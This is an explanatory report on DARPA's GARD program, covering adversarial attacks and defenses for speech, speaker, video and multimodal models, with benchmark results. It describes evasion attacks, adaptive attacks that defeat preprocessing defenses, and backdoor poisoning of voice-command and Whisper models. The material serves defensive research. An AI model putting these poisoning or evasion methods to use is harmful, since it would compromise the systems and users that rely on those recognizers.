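# DARPA's GARD program beyond still images: adversarial robustness for audio, video, overhead and multimodal systems

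## What did GARD ask for beyond still images, and what could its tools test?

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. It paid universities and companies to defend machine learning systems against inputs that an opponent has altered to fool them. DARPA announced the program in February 2019, planned four years of work starting that December, and ended its funding in 2024. About 15 organizations took part, including IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, the nonprofit research center MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies. Most earlier research in the field had dealt with photographs, but GARD also covered speech, video, overhead imagery and systems with more than one sensor, which researchers knew much less about.

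### Attacks and defenses in brief

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. DARPA's launch announcement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), described a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a human driver would have had no trouble with it. This is an evasion attack, because the attacker changes the input to a model that is already trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data instead. For example, they might mix a car horn into some of the sound clips and change those clips' labels, so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen label whenever a recording contains the horn.

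Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's structure and weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and watch the outputs. A blind attacker can do neither, and has to hope that an attack built on another model will also work on this one. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it must defeat. Much of the disagreement over whether a defense works is about whether anyone has tried an adaptive attack on it.

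The standard evasion attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes how to change each pixel or audio sample to raise the model's error (the gradient), takes a small step in that direction, trims the total change back to a fixed limit, and repeats. Adversarial training is a defense in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model the right answers to them. In 2019, DARPA considered this defense promising but slow, and effective only against changes of the type and size used in training.

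Compression is a defense that needs much less computation. JPEG, MP3 and video formats discard detail that people hardly notice, which may include the attacker's changes. But an attacker can take the compression into account. Compression involves rounding, which leaves PGD without a usable gradient. A simple workaround is to compress the input, run the model, and then calculate the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. This approximation is crude, but it lets a white-box attack work through the defense. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation for *art.defences.preprocessor* lists it as the default for the toolbox's input-cleaning defenses.

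### The plan of 2019

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) solicited research proposals for theory, defenses or both. A separate contract covered a testbed for attacking the defenses. No organization could hold both kinds of contract, so that none would evaluate its own work.

GARD required every defense team to test on still images and on audio, video or both. Teams could add other modalities (kinds of input data), such as text, infrared or lidar (laser ranging). DARPA reasoned that deployed systems increasingly took in sound, lidar and radio signals, while research on attacks had remained focused on images. The literature on audio was a fraction of the size of that on images and, by DARPA's account, included no physical attacks on audio. Video tools mostly applied still-image methods frame by frame, and DARPA encouraged video teams to also use information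 about how the video changed over time.

The work was to grow harder over three phases:

- Phase 1, of 12 months, used one sensor at a time. Audio teams had to classify sounds and to identify speakers from a set of 20 people with the same language and accent. Video teams had to identify and locate objects.
- Phase 2, of 18 months, moved to several sensors of the same kind, such as multiple cameras or audio streams. It also brought in black-box attacks, combinations of attacks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants through poisoning.
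- Phase 3, also of 18 months, was to combine different kinds of sensor, with "audio + video" as the example, and to give attackers white-box knowledge.

From Phase 2 on, audio teams would also have to handle sound prediction and limited-vocabulary speech-to-text, and the still images would include additional channels such as depth or infrared. DARPA wanted at least one physical-world evaluation in each phase.

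Defense teams were not to invent new attacks, a restriction that affects all the results that followed. Development and evaluation relied on published attacks, which the testbed team would implement and adapt to each scenario. Many were available for photographs, but defenses face an easier test in modalities where few attacks have been published. DARPA anticipated this problem and promised to renegotiate a team's work if there were too few attacks.

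### How DARPA scored a defense

The scoring used four accuracies on the same task. N is the accuracy of the undefended model without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack. M is the accuracy under attack with the new defense in place, and B the accuracy under attack with an existing, baseline defense. Two ratios follow, the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

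DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the defense restores. Suppose a speaker identification model is right 90% of the time, an attack cuts that to 10%, MP3 compression raises it to 30%, and a new defense raises it to 70%. The new defense recovers 60 of the 80 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.75. Compression recovers only 20, so the new defense's DIBD is 60/20, or 3. The DFOM formula also works for error rates, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

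In Phase 1, GARD set targets of a DFOM above 0.3 and a DIBD above 1.3 for images, sound and video. In Phase 2, the DFOM target rose to 0.7 for all three, while the DIBD target rose to 2 for images and 10 for sound and video. By Phase 3, a defense had to restore more than 95% of the lost accuracy in every modality, with a DIBD above 3 for images and above 100 for sound and video.

Meeting the DIBD target of 100 for sound and video depends more on a weak baseline than on a strong new defense. DIBD is the new defense's DFOM divided by the baseline's DFOM, and a new defense can hardly score above 1, which is full recovery. DIBD can therefore exceed 100 only if the baseline restores less than 1% of the performance lost to the attack. In the speaker example, even a perfect defense would have a DIBD of only 4. To reach 100, it would need a baseline that raised accuracy from 10% to no more than 10.8%.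 If the baseline lowers performance further, DIBD becomes negative and meaningless. DARPA gave no reason for the number, but it makes sense only if the planners expected existing defenses for sound and video to be almost useless.

The choice of baseline also matters because any new defense gets a higher DIBD against a weaker one. DARPA suggested the "Madry defense", named after the researcher Aleksander Madry, which is adversarial training with PGD. The testbed the program later built mostly supplied compression instead. DFOM is the more dependable of the two metrics, but it leaves out how much the defense reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking.

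### ART supplies the parts, Armory runs the test

The program's experiments used two open-source tools. One, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), is a library of separate attacks, defenses, and model wrappers, developed mainly by IBM. The wrappers give different models a common interface, so the same attack can run against many of them. ART began outside GARD as a way for academics to share methods, and GARD then set out to develop it into a standard (DARPA, 2021).

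Armory, built by Two Six, runs whole experiments from a configuration file in which the user names the dataset, model, attack, defense and measurements. It runs each experiment in a container, an isolated software environment that makes the test repeatable elsewhere. Armory's attacks and defenses build on those in ART, so a tester can swap one for another without rewriting the rest. Each scenario also sets a threat model, which defines the attacker's goal and what the attacker may change.

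The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) includes two attacks on speech recognition: the Carlini and Wagner attack, and Imperceptible ASR (automatic speech recognition), which hides its changes beneath louder sounds. Its video attacks include Frame Saliency, which alters the most influential frames first; Over-the-Air Flickering, which shifts the color of whole frames; and Adversarial Texture, which puts a misleading pattern on a surface in the scene to confuse a tracker. Its defenses include MP3 compression and resampling for audio, video compression for video, and JPEG compression for images or video. ART also has wrappers for three families of speech recognizer (DeepSpeech, Espresso and Lingvo) and a separate module for object tracking.

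The table below lists what Armory offered beyond ordinary photographs. It draws on Armory's *Scenarios* and the file list of the final Armory repository. "Masked PGD" is PGD confined to one region of the input, and DPatch is a patch attack on object detectors.

| Modality | Task | Dataset | Baseline model | Attacks | Baseline defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Speech recognition | LibriSpeech | DeepSpeech 2; later HuBERT Large | Imperceptible ASR, PGD, Kenansville | MP3 compression |
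| Audio | Speaker identification | LibriSpeech | SincNet; a spectrogram model | PGD | None listed |
| Audio | Spoken commands, with poisoned training data | Speech Commands | Audio ResNet | Backdoor with false labels | Filters that remove suspect training data; DP-InstaHide |
| Video | Action recognition | UCF101 | MARS | Frame Saliency, masked PGD, flickering, frame border | Video compression |
| Video | Tracking one pedestrian | CARLA Video Tracking | GoTurn | Adversarial Texture | Video compression |
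| Video | Tracking several pedestrians | CARLA Multi-Object Tracking | ByteTrack with Faster R-CNN | Robust DPatch, Adversarial Patch | JPEG, frame by frame |
| Overhead images | Scene classification | RESISC45 | DenseNet-121 | No fixed list | JPEG |
| Overhead images | Object detection | xView | Faster R-CNN | Masked PGD, Robust DPatch | JPEG |
| Radar with optical | Classifying local climate zones | So2Sat | Two-branch network, joined at the last layer | Masked PGD on one sensor | JPEG for many channels |
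| Color with depth | Object detection, street-level and overhead | CARLA Object Detection; CARLA Overhead | Faster R-CNN | Robust DPatch, Adversarial Patch | JPEG |

Some of the attacks in the table, including the Kenansville attack and the frame border attack on video, are Armory's own code on top of ART. The Kenansville attack removes the weaker frequencies from a recording, a change listeners barely notice.

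The CARLA datasets come from a driving simulator, and their scenes contain a green panel. The attacker puts a pattern on the panel and adjusts it for the recorded lighting and viewing angle, as if it were a printed poster hanging there. The rules differ between the two multimodal scenarios: in So2Sat the attacker may alter either the radar or the optical data but not both, while in the CARLA scenes the patch alters color and depth together. For speech, the attacker may aim for any wrong transcript, a particular sentence, or a transcript that contradicts the original while changing few words.

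### How far delivery matched the plan

DARPA asked for speech-to-text with a limited dictionary, and Armory went further by testing recognizers on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks. But Armory doesn't cover other parts of the plan. It has no scenario for sound prediction, and none with several microphones or cameras on one scene, which was to be the focus of Phase 2. Its audio tests are also digital. The speaker scenario assumes a perfect acoustic channel, and the speech recognition scenario adds at most one channel with echoes, so neither includes an attack played through a loudspeaker into a room.

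The clearest gap is audio combined with video, which was DARPA's example for Phase 3. As far as the public record shows, Armory never released such a scenario. The final repository has scenario code for action recognition, tracking and speech, but its only multimodal scenarios pair radar with optical imagery and color with depth. Its stored evaluation settings, which run up to the seventh round, contain no audio-video test. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, a copy of the release notes, lists none in the later versions up to the last, including an October 2023 release for the eighth round. Even the action recognition model for UCF101 takes only images as input.

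DARPA did not explain the change. A likely reason is that the rule on modalities let a team choose audio or video without doing both, so a combined test would have suited only the teams that had done both. Every team had to work on still images, and radar, optical and depth data all come as grids of numbers, much like a photograph. The substitution was sensible, but it limited what GARD could learn about multimodal defense. Radar and optical images of the same ground line up point by point, whereas a defense that checks a soundtrack against a picture would have to match events in time.

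### The handover and the tools since 2024

Bruce Draper, who took over from the first program manager, Hava Siegelmann, shortly before the work began, did not expect GARD to settle the contest between attack and defense. Interviewed in 2023 for Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, he doubted that anyone could devise "one defense that will be perfect forever", since computer security had never had one. He hoped developers would share ART's interfaces, so that when a new attack appeared, someone could write a defense and everyone else could install it quickly. Armory was for people who test systems before use. Draper also thought theory lagged behind practice, since machine learning had no equivalent to cryptographers' ability to relate a key's length to the security it provides.

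DARPA's funding was to end in 2024, with IBM continuing ART and Two Six continuing Armory. ART's version 1.20.0 added newer YOLO object detectors and dropped two old frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the tools that existed only for them, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. The Lingvo speech wrapper, which depends on TensorFlow 1, presumably went as well. Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* dates version 1.20.1 to July 2025. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page shows that developers were still changing the code that December, but version 1.20.1 was still the newest on Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* list in June 2026.

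Development of the original Armory has stopped, with the last code change made on January 19, 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*. On PyPI's *armory testbed* page, where Python users download the package, a notice states that it is reserved for GARD's own teams, and everyone else is directed to its successor, Armory Library. Armory's *open source strategy* explains that Two Six started Armory Library in 2023 as a copy of the original for JATIC, a Defense Department testing project, and expected the two to diverge radically.

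The successor to GARD's old testing package, *armory-library*, is narrower. Two Six describes it, in text reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, as specializing in evasion attacks, with poisoning left for later releases. The description gives image classification and object detection as example tasks and doesn't mention audio or video. Development continued until at least July 14, 2025, the date of the last change recorded in Ecosyste.ms' September 2025 data. Anyone who wants to rerun GARD's speech or tracking scenarios as the program ran them still needs the old package.

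## How well could speech and speaker recognition be defended?

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of thousands of air-pressure values per second. Attackers usually add a faint noise to it. Testers describe how faint with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the speech x with the added noise δ in decibels (dB):

SNR = 20 log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means a quieter attack. The noise has a tenth of the speech's amplitude at 20 dB and a hundredth at 40 dB. People typically struggle to hear the noise when the ratio is above 20 to 25 dB, according to *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021).

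Speaker identification produces a single label, as image classification does. Speech recognition produces a transcript, which can be partly right. Its word error rate (WER) can exceed 1 if the recognizer adds enough extra words. When the attacker is aiming for a particular sentence, the transcript can be compared with both the true text and the target text. A high WER against the true text means the attack ruined the transcript, while a low WER against the target text means the attacker got the sentence they wanted.

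### Armory's results for transcription

Armory's tests used PGD, Kenansville and Imperceptible ASR. Kenansville needs no gradients. Imperceptible ASR first finds a noise that produces the attacker's sentence, then reshapes that noise with a model of human hearing.

Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* gives results for DeepSpeech 2, an older recognizer that researchers often attack. Without an attack, its WER was about 0.10, which rose to 0.13 with MP3 compression. The table shows some of the results under attack, all measured against the true text.

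| Attack | SNR | WER, undefended | WER with MP3 | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenansville | 20 dB | 0.27 | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| Kenansville | 40 dB | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1,000 |
| PGD, any wrong transcript | 20 dB | 0.46 | 0.53 | 100 |
| PGD, any wrong transcript | 40 dB | 0.33 | 0.36 | 100 |
| PGD, random target sentence | 20 dB | 1.03 | 1.01 | 100 |
| PGD, random target sentence | 40 dB | 0.88 | 0.84 | 100 |
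| PGD, any wrong transcript, with echoes | 20 dB | 0.96 | No result | 100 |

Compression made the untargeted attacks more damaging. The 20 dB PGD attack cut accuracy, measured as 1 − WER, from 0.90 to 0.54, and compression lowered it to 0.47. The DFOM, the share of lost accuracy that a defense restores, is therefore (0.47 − 0.54) / (0.90 − 0.54), or about −0.19. GARD's first-phase target was a DFOM above 0.3.

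Even the undefended figure of 0.46 understates the danger, because Armory's untargeted attack was evidently far from the strongest available. PGD with a random target sentence did more than twice as much damage at the same loudness, though ruining the transcript was only a side effect. Olivier and Raj's untargeted PGD raised the same model's WER to 100% with quieter noise, at 25 dB.

Under the Imperceptible ASR attack, the word error rate over 320 recordings fell from 0.63 after 100 steps of the attack's first stage to 0.20 after 200 and 0.11 after 400. Armory doesn't state which text it used to calculate these rates, but more steps should strengthen an attack, so they almost certainly measure errors against the attacker's target sentence. If so, the recognizer was producing nearly all of that sentence by 400 steps. There are no results with the MP3 defense because it was incompatible with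 the attack. Results for HuBERT, the newer recognizer that replaced DeepSpeech 2 in Armory, are listed only as "coming soon".

WER can also understate a serious error. Changing "he is a good person" to "he is a bad person" reverses the meaning, but only one word in five is wrong. Armory's meaning-reversal test therefore used PGD with target sentences that changed a few key words, and counted how many transcripts agreed with the original, contradicted it or did neither. Without an attack or a defense, 95 of 100 transcripts kept the meaning. At 40 dB the attack cut that to 43, and compression brought it back to 66, a DFOM of 0.44. Compression helped less against louder attacks, raising the count from 4 to 19 at 30 dB and from 1 to 2 at 20 dB.

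Compression probably did better here because this attacker needed particular words in particular places, and a small change to the audio could prevent that. An attacker who accepts any mistake benefits from the errors that compression introduces.

### Speaker recognition and the vocoder

The most detailed GARD study of speaker recognition was *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), by Joshi, Villalba and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University. They used Armory's task, in which a model must identify the speaker in each of 1,283 recordings by 20 men and 20 women. Their x-vector model converts short slices of sound into features, pools these over time into one vector for the whole recording, and picks a speaker from that vector.

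They tried four defenses that clean the input before the model receives it:

- Randomized smoothing adds random noise to drown out the attacker's. The team used a single noisy copy of each recording, since more copies didn't help, and trained the model to cope with the noise.
- Defense-GAN, borrowed from image research, searches for the closest clean-looking spectrogram that a generative network can produce. A spectrogram is a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time.
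- A variational autoencoder (VAE) squeezes the spectrogram through a narrow bottleneck and reconstructs it, which should preserve the speech and lose small changes.
- A vocoder reduces the recording to a spectrogram with 80 frequency bands, throws away the original waveform, and generates a new one from the spectrogram and random noise. It has learned from ordinary speech, so its output should sound like ordinary speech, without the attacker's fine detail.

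All the attacks on these defenses were adaptive. In the weaker attacks, the attacker runs the real defense but only approximates its gradient. In the stronger ones, the attacker has the defense's weights and calculates the gradient exactly. The table gives the percentage of recordings identified correctly under a PGD attack. Each limit in the table is the largest change allowed to any one of the waveform's values, which range from −1 to 1. A change of 0.1 is plainly audible.

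| Defense | Gradient through the cleaning model | No attack | Limit 0.001 | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | – | 75.5 | 72.7 | 39.4 | 8.9 |
| Smoothing | – | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 18.9 |
| Defense-GAN | Approximate | 96.3 | 23.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| VAE | Approximate | 98.9 | 67.2 | 12.7 | 0.9 |
| VAE | Exact | 99.4 | 35.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
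| Vocoder | Approximate | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.2 |
| Vocoder | Exact | 97.0 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Smoothing, then vocoder | Approximate | 95.6 | 94.8 | 96.9 | 95.5 |
| Smoothing, then vocoder | Exact | 95.8 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 14.4 |

The paper's main result is that smoothing followed by the vocoder averaged 93% accuracy across twelve attacks, against 52% for the undefended model. Several of the attacks were weak. Five took only a single step, and the undefended model mostly withstood them. Another reused noise made for a different model and had no effect.

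The 93% also depends on the attacker using an approximate gradient. When an attacker has the vocoder's weights and can use the exact gradient, the same twelve results average about 76%, which is what smoothing achieves alone, so the vocoder adds almost nothing. Longer attacks of 50 or 100 steps also reduced the combination's accuracy to between 70% and 78%, even with the approximate gradient.

Speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker, proved harder to protect. Its usual measure is the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject people equally often. A PGD attack with a limit of 0.001 raised that rate from 2.2% to 50%, the same as guessing. Smoothing with the vocoder held the rate to 28% under attack but raised it to 21% without one, which few people would accept in a voice login.

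### Smoothing a transcript

In its full form, randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. That works when the model is choosing among 40 speakers. But Olivier and Raj, of Carnegie Mellon University, found that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produced 100 different transcripts, so there was usually no most common one. DARPA and the Army Research Laboratory funded their study, though its acknowledgments don't mention GARD.

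Olivier and Raj used ROVER to combine 16 transcripts from one recognizer by voting on individual words. ROVER, which the US standards agency NIST introduced in 1997 to combine several speech recognizers, lines up transcripts by the timing of their words and picks the most frequent word at each position. With their stronger noise setting, DeepSpeech 2 had a word error rate (WER) of 63% on a single noisy copy, 69% with voting on whole sentences and 50% with ROVER. Training the model on noisy speech helped far more, cutting the WER to 16%, or 12% with ROVER. The undefended model's WER on clean speech was 9.7%.

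They then attacked the defended model adaptively, averaging the gradient over 16 noisy runs. Untargeted PGD had to lower the SNR to between 10 and 15 dB to ruin the transcripts completely, compared with 25 dB for the undefended model and 20 dB for MP3 compression. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest noise that produces a chosen sentence, succeeded at 27 dB without a defense, 16 dB with MP3 and 8 dB with the strongest smoothing. The smoothing therefore didn't stop the attack, but the noise needed about nine times the amplitude, which anyone could hear.

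Smoothing can also come with a proof. Suppose that, with probability p above one half, a noisy copy's transcript stays within some WER of a given sentence. Then the probability stays above one half after any change to the recording whose total size is below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p))

where σ is the strength of the added noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee is narrow in practice. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.026 for the entire recording. Spread over 100,000 values, that allows a typical change of less than one ten-thousandth to each. Estimating p with confidence also takes thousands of runs per recording.

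*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), another GARD study by the Johns Hopkins team, had tested simpler smoothing, with one noisy copy and no vote. The team attacked 100 recordings with Imperceptible ASR. Without a defense, WER against the attacker's sentence was 5% for DeepSpeech 2 and 4% for Espresso, a newer Transformer model. Smoothing plus training on noise raised these to 87% and 26%, so Espresso still produced most of what the attacker wanted. Both models still missed almost all of the true words.

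The vocoder did much better in the first test. It kept both models from transcribing the attacker's target sentence, and with noise training it cut Espresso's WER against the true text from 103% to 16%. But the attacker in that test couldn't compute gradients through the vocoder. When Żelasko and colleagues allowed this on DeepSpeech 2, WER against the true text rose from 37% to 98%. The model still didn't produce the target sentence, and WER against that sentence was 93%. They didn't repeat the test on Espresso because it required too much computation, so its 16% may also depend on the attacker lacking those gradients.

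A third GARD study from the group found better protection against attackers who know the defense. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) put a denoiser, a network trained to remove adversarial noise, in front of a recognizer. They attacked the pair with 500 steps of PGD, computing gradients through both and limiting the perturbation to 0.01. The word error rate against the true text was 98% without a defense, 94% with a denoiser trained only on stored attacks, and 69% with adversarial training of the recognizer itself.

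The best result came from generating fresh attacks on the pair during training and updating only the denoiser. WER under attack fell to 25%, giving a DFOM of 0.78, while WER on clean speech rose only from 4.5% to 5.7%. That DFOM would have met GARD's second-phase target of 0.7. With a limit of 0.1, though, WER was still 83%.

### Poisoned voice commands

Armory's scenario for poisoned voice commands uses a whistle or a clap as the hidden trigger, according to Armory's *Poisoning* (2022).

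*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested this poisoning scenario for GARD on one-second voice commands. The attacker added a quiet clap to 10% of the training clips in the "unknown words" class and relabeled them "left". The trained model then classified 99.75% of test clips from that class as "left" when they contained the clap.

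Two filters from image research failed to stop the attack. Activation clustering, which looks for odd groups in the trained model's internal responses, found only 4% of the poisoned clips. Spectral signatures, which looks for statistical outliers in those responses, removed 70% of the poisoned clips and 43% of the clean ones. With either filter, the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time, because a few dozen poisoned clips are enough.

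The team's own filter uses DINO, another method from image research, to learn features from the sound alone. It then sorts the clips into 1,000 clusters and discards any clip whose label differs from the majority label in its cluster. A clip of some other word labeled "left" stands out because similar clips have correct labels. With a second round of clustering, the filter removed 99.7% of the poisoned clips and 5.5% of the clean ones, and attack success fell to 0.25%.

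But when the clap was five times louder, the filter caught almost none of the poisoned clips and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. The clips with loud claps probably formed their own clusters, where "left" was the majority label.

Attackers also don't need to relabel data. In *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024), Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues kept the labels but altered the sound of 10% of the "deactivate" clips so that a similar model classified them as "activate", then added a car horn. After training on this data, the target model classified 99.8% of "activate" commands with the horn as "deactivate". The denoiser from the 2022 study left attack success at 82%, while a detector of adversarial noise cut it to 1%. The attacker hadn't planned for either defense, so the detector's result is a best case.

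### Speech models since GARD

Newer recognizers make fewer mistakes in noisy rooms but are still vulnerable to attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recognizer, remains highly vulnerable despite its training on large and varied data. Some recent attacks add the same short sound to the start of any recording so that the transcript comes out blank. The paper itself searches for attacks by regenerating speech with voice conversion, which changes how a voice sounds while keeping the words. An SNR limit is of little use for describing such an attack, and a vocoder might well reproduce it faithfully.

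Backdoors have become subtler too. *GhostWord* (2026) plants a backdoor in a small version of Whisper, altering only part of a transcript. When triggered, it worked 91% of the time but raised WER only from 15% to 26%, whereas an older backdoor, BadNet, raised it to 98.5%. Preprocessing that stopped BadNet completely had no effect on GhostWord. Two defenses that modify the model cut GhostWord's success rate to 13% and 2%, but left WER on clean speech at 71% and 59%, which makes the recognizer useless.

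Researchers have also tested attacks by playing them aloud in a room, which Armory's audio scenarios never did. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) uses adversarial audio to protect people's privacy from commercial recognizers and those built on large language models. In its tests, a laptop's speakers played the altered speech to phones running Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri. The tests used only ten altered clips per method, so they are better evidence that the approach is feasible than of how often it works.

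### What had to change for audio

Randomized smoothing needed the least change of the image defenses to work for speaker identification. The model had to be trained to work with noisy audio, and one noisy copy of each recording was enough. Transcription also required a way to choose words by vote.

Adversarial training was harder to transfer from images to audio. In speaker recognition, it reduced clean accuracy by a quarter, and training against PGD with perturbation limits above 0.01 failed to converge. The Johns Hopkins team made it practical for transcription by applying it to a small denoiser and leaving the recognizer unchanged. Defense-GAN never worked well because it blurred the spectrograms so much that the team had to blend half of the original back in, which also restored half of the attack.

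Clustering could still be used against poisoning, but the features had to come from a model that hadn't been trained on the attacker's labels. The vocoder and the word-by-word vote came from speech research, and neither has an obvious counterpart for photographs.

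## How well could video recognition and tracking be defended?

A video is a sequence of still images, so an attacker can alter each frame as if it were a photograph. The attacker can also change just a few frames, make the whole video flicker faintly, or put a pattern in a border around the unaltered scene. There are more values to change, too. Forty color frames of 112 by 112 pixels hold about 1.5 million values, ten times as many as a photograph at the size image classifiers commonly use. But a defender can check whether things move plausibly from one frame to the next, which a single image doesn't allow.

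### Action recognition and compression

Armory tests action recognition on UCF101, a set of 13,320 clips of 101 actions, such as pole vaulting and playing the flute. The model, MARS, receives only color frames but was trained to imitate a network that uses optical flow, a map of how far each pixel moves between frames. The attacker is the video's author, who can alter the video before distributing it and succeeds if the model gives any wrong label.

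One version of the Frame Saliency attack alters one frame at a time until the model makes a mistake, and the other alters the video in a single step. The strength of masked PGD and the frame border attack depends on the area they cover. The flickering attack includes penalties that keep its color shifts small and gradual.

The table gives the percentage of videos classified correctly, with 100 videos tested per row. Without an attack, the model got 92% right, and compression barely changed that.

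| Attack | Strength | Undefended | With video compression | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame Saliency, frame by frame | 0.004 | 0 | 81 | 0.88 |
| Frame Saliency, frame by frame | 0.008 | 0 | 47 | 0.51 |
| Frame Saliency, frame by frame | 0.015 | 0 | 23 | 0.25 |
| Masked PGD | 10% of the frame | 2 | 1 | −0.01 |
| Frame border | 10% of the frame | 0 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Flickering | Hardest to see | 51 | 44 | −0.17 |
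| Flickering | Easiest to see | 37 | 38 | 0.02 |

Compression helped only against very faint changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one of a pixel's 256 brightness levels, a difference that compression easily discards. A patch or border is visible picture content, so compression preserves it, and probably preserves a color shift across a whole frame too.

The frame-by-frame attack only narrowly misled the model, leaving the correct action among its five best guesses 96% of the time, compared with 26% for the single-step attack. Yet at the faintest setting, compression restored nearly as many videos after the single-step attack (79%) as after the frame-by-frame attack. The size of the change evidently mattered more than how badly it had misled the model.

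### Adversarial training

Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, studied adversarial training at Johns Hopkins with GARD funding. They found that PGD needs careful tuning on video. Steps that are too small produce a weak attack, and so do steps that are too large. For limits ε from 1 to 12 brightness levels, the most damaging step size was

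α ≈ 0.2(ε + 1)

or 1.8 levels per step for a limit of 8.

Using that step size in training backfired. Accuracy on unaltered videos fell from 92% to 29%, and the model also did worse under most attacks than one trained with crude steps of 8 levels. The model may have learned little from attacks that it had no chance of resisting. Kinfu and Vidal therefore tried three other ways to train:

- Adaptive training varies the limit between 0 and 12. It picks each limit with probability P(εᵢ) = Lᵢ / Σⱼ Lⱼ, where Lᵢ is the model's current error under attacks of that size, so the model practices most on the attacks it handles worst.
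- Curriculum training starts without an attack and gradually raises the limit to 12.
- Generative training puts a cleaning network in front of the classifier and trains the two together. The cleaner is a video version of APE-GAN, an image defense in which one network removes the attacker's noise while another tries to tell cleaned images from originals.

The table gives their accuracy on UCF101 in percent, under PGD with the most damaging step size.

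| Training | No attack | Limit 4 | Limit 8 | Limit 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| PGD, limit 8, most damaging steps | 28.8 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 10.6 |
| PGD, limit 8, crude steps | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 |
| Adaptive | 54.5 | 38.3 | 25.7 | 18.7 |
| Curriculum, rising limit | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 |
| Curriculum, falling limit | 47.8 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Generative, cleaner not attacked | 81.1 | 72.6 | 63.8 | 56.6 |

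Curriculum training did best among the methods that don't clean the input, but its DFOM was only 0.30 at a perturbation limit of 8, about GARD's target for the first phase. The generative version reached 0.68, but that score is not comparable because the attacks did not account for the network that cleans the input. The vocoder defense for speech also looked excellent until attackers could compute exact gradients through it.

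Training on one kind of attack also gives little protection against others. In Lo and Patel's *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020), a model trained on PGD kept 49% accuracy under PGD, but only 5% when the attacker filled a rectangle in each frame and less than 1% under a border attack. A model trained on rectangles scored 69% against rectangles, 54% against borders and 13% against PGD.

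The MultiBN defense gives one network three sets of batch normalization layers, which rescale its internal values. One set is for unaltered videos, one for videos with noise spread across the frame and one for videos with patches, and a detector chooses among them. For 35% of videos, MultiBN's classification was correct both without an attack and under all four attacks tested, twice the share of the best rival method. But the attacks ran for only five steps, and Kinfu and Vidal criticized them as weak.

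Kinfu and Vidal instead used adaptive training to choose among attack types: both versions of Frame Saliency, masked PGD and frame borders. On 100 videos, the resulting model's accuracy was 93% without an attack, about 75% under Frame Saliency, 68% under masked PGD and 80% under border attacks. With compression alone, accuracy was 7% under masked PGD and 10% under border attacks. Flickering, which the training had left out, cut the model's accuracy to 53%, only 11 points above that of an undefended model.

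The generative version scored higher still, at 82% to 87% on the attacks used in training, but only 79% on unaltered videos. Because it scored higher on attacked videos than on unaltered ones, these attacks were not a serious test of the cleaning network.

### Motion checks and purification

*Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2022) describes a Columbia University defense that uses time directly. The paper's acknowledgments list SAIL-ON, another DARPA program, and a "GE/DARPA grant", but not GARD.

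They noticed that noise designed only to change the label also corrupts the optical flow. When the flow is right, following a pixel's motion into the next frame should lead to a pixel of about the same brightness. The defense measures the mismatch as

L = (1/n) Σ |Iₜ₊₁(x + u, y + v) − Iₜ(x, y)|

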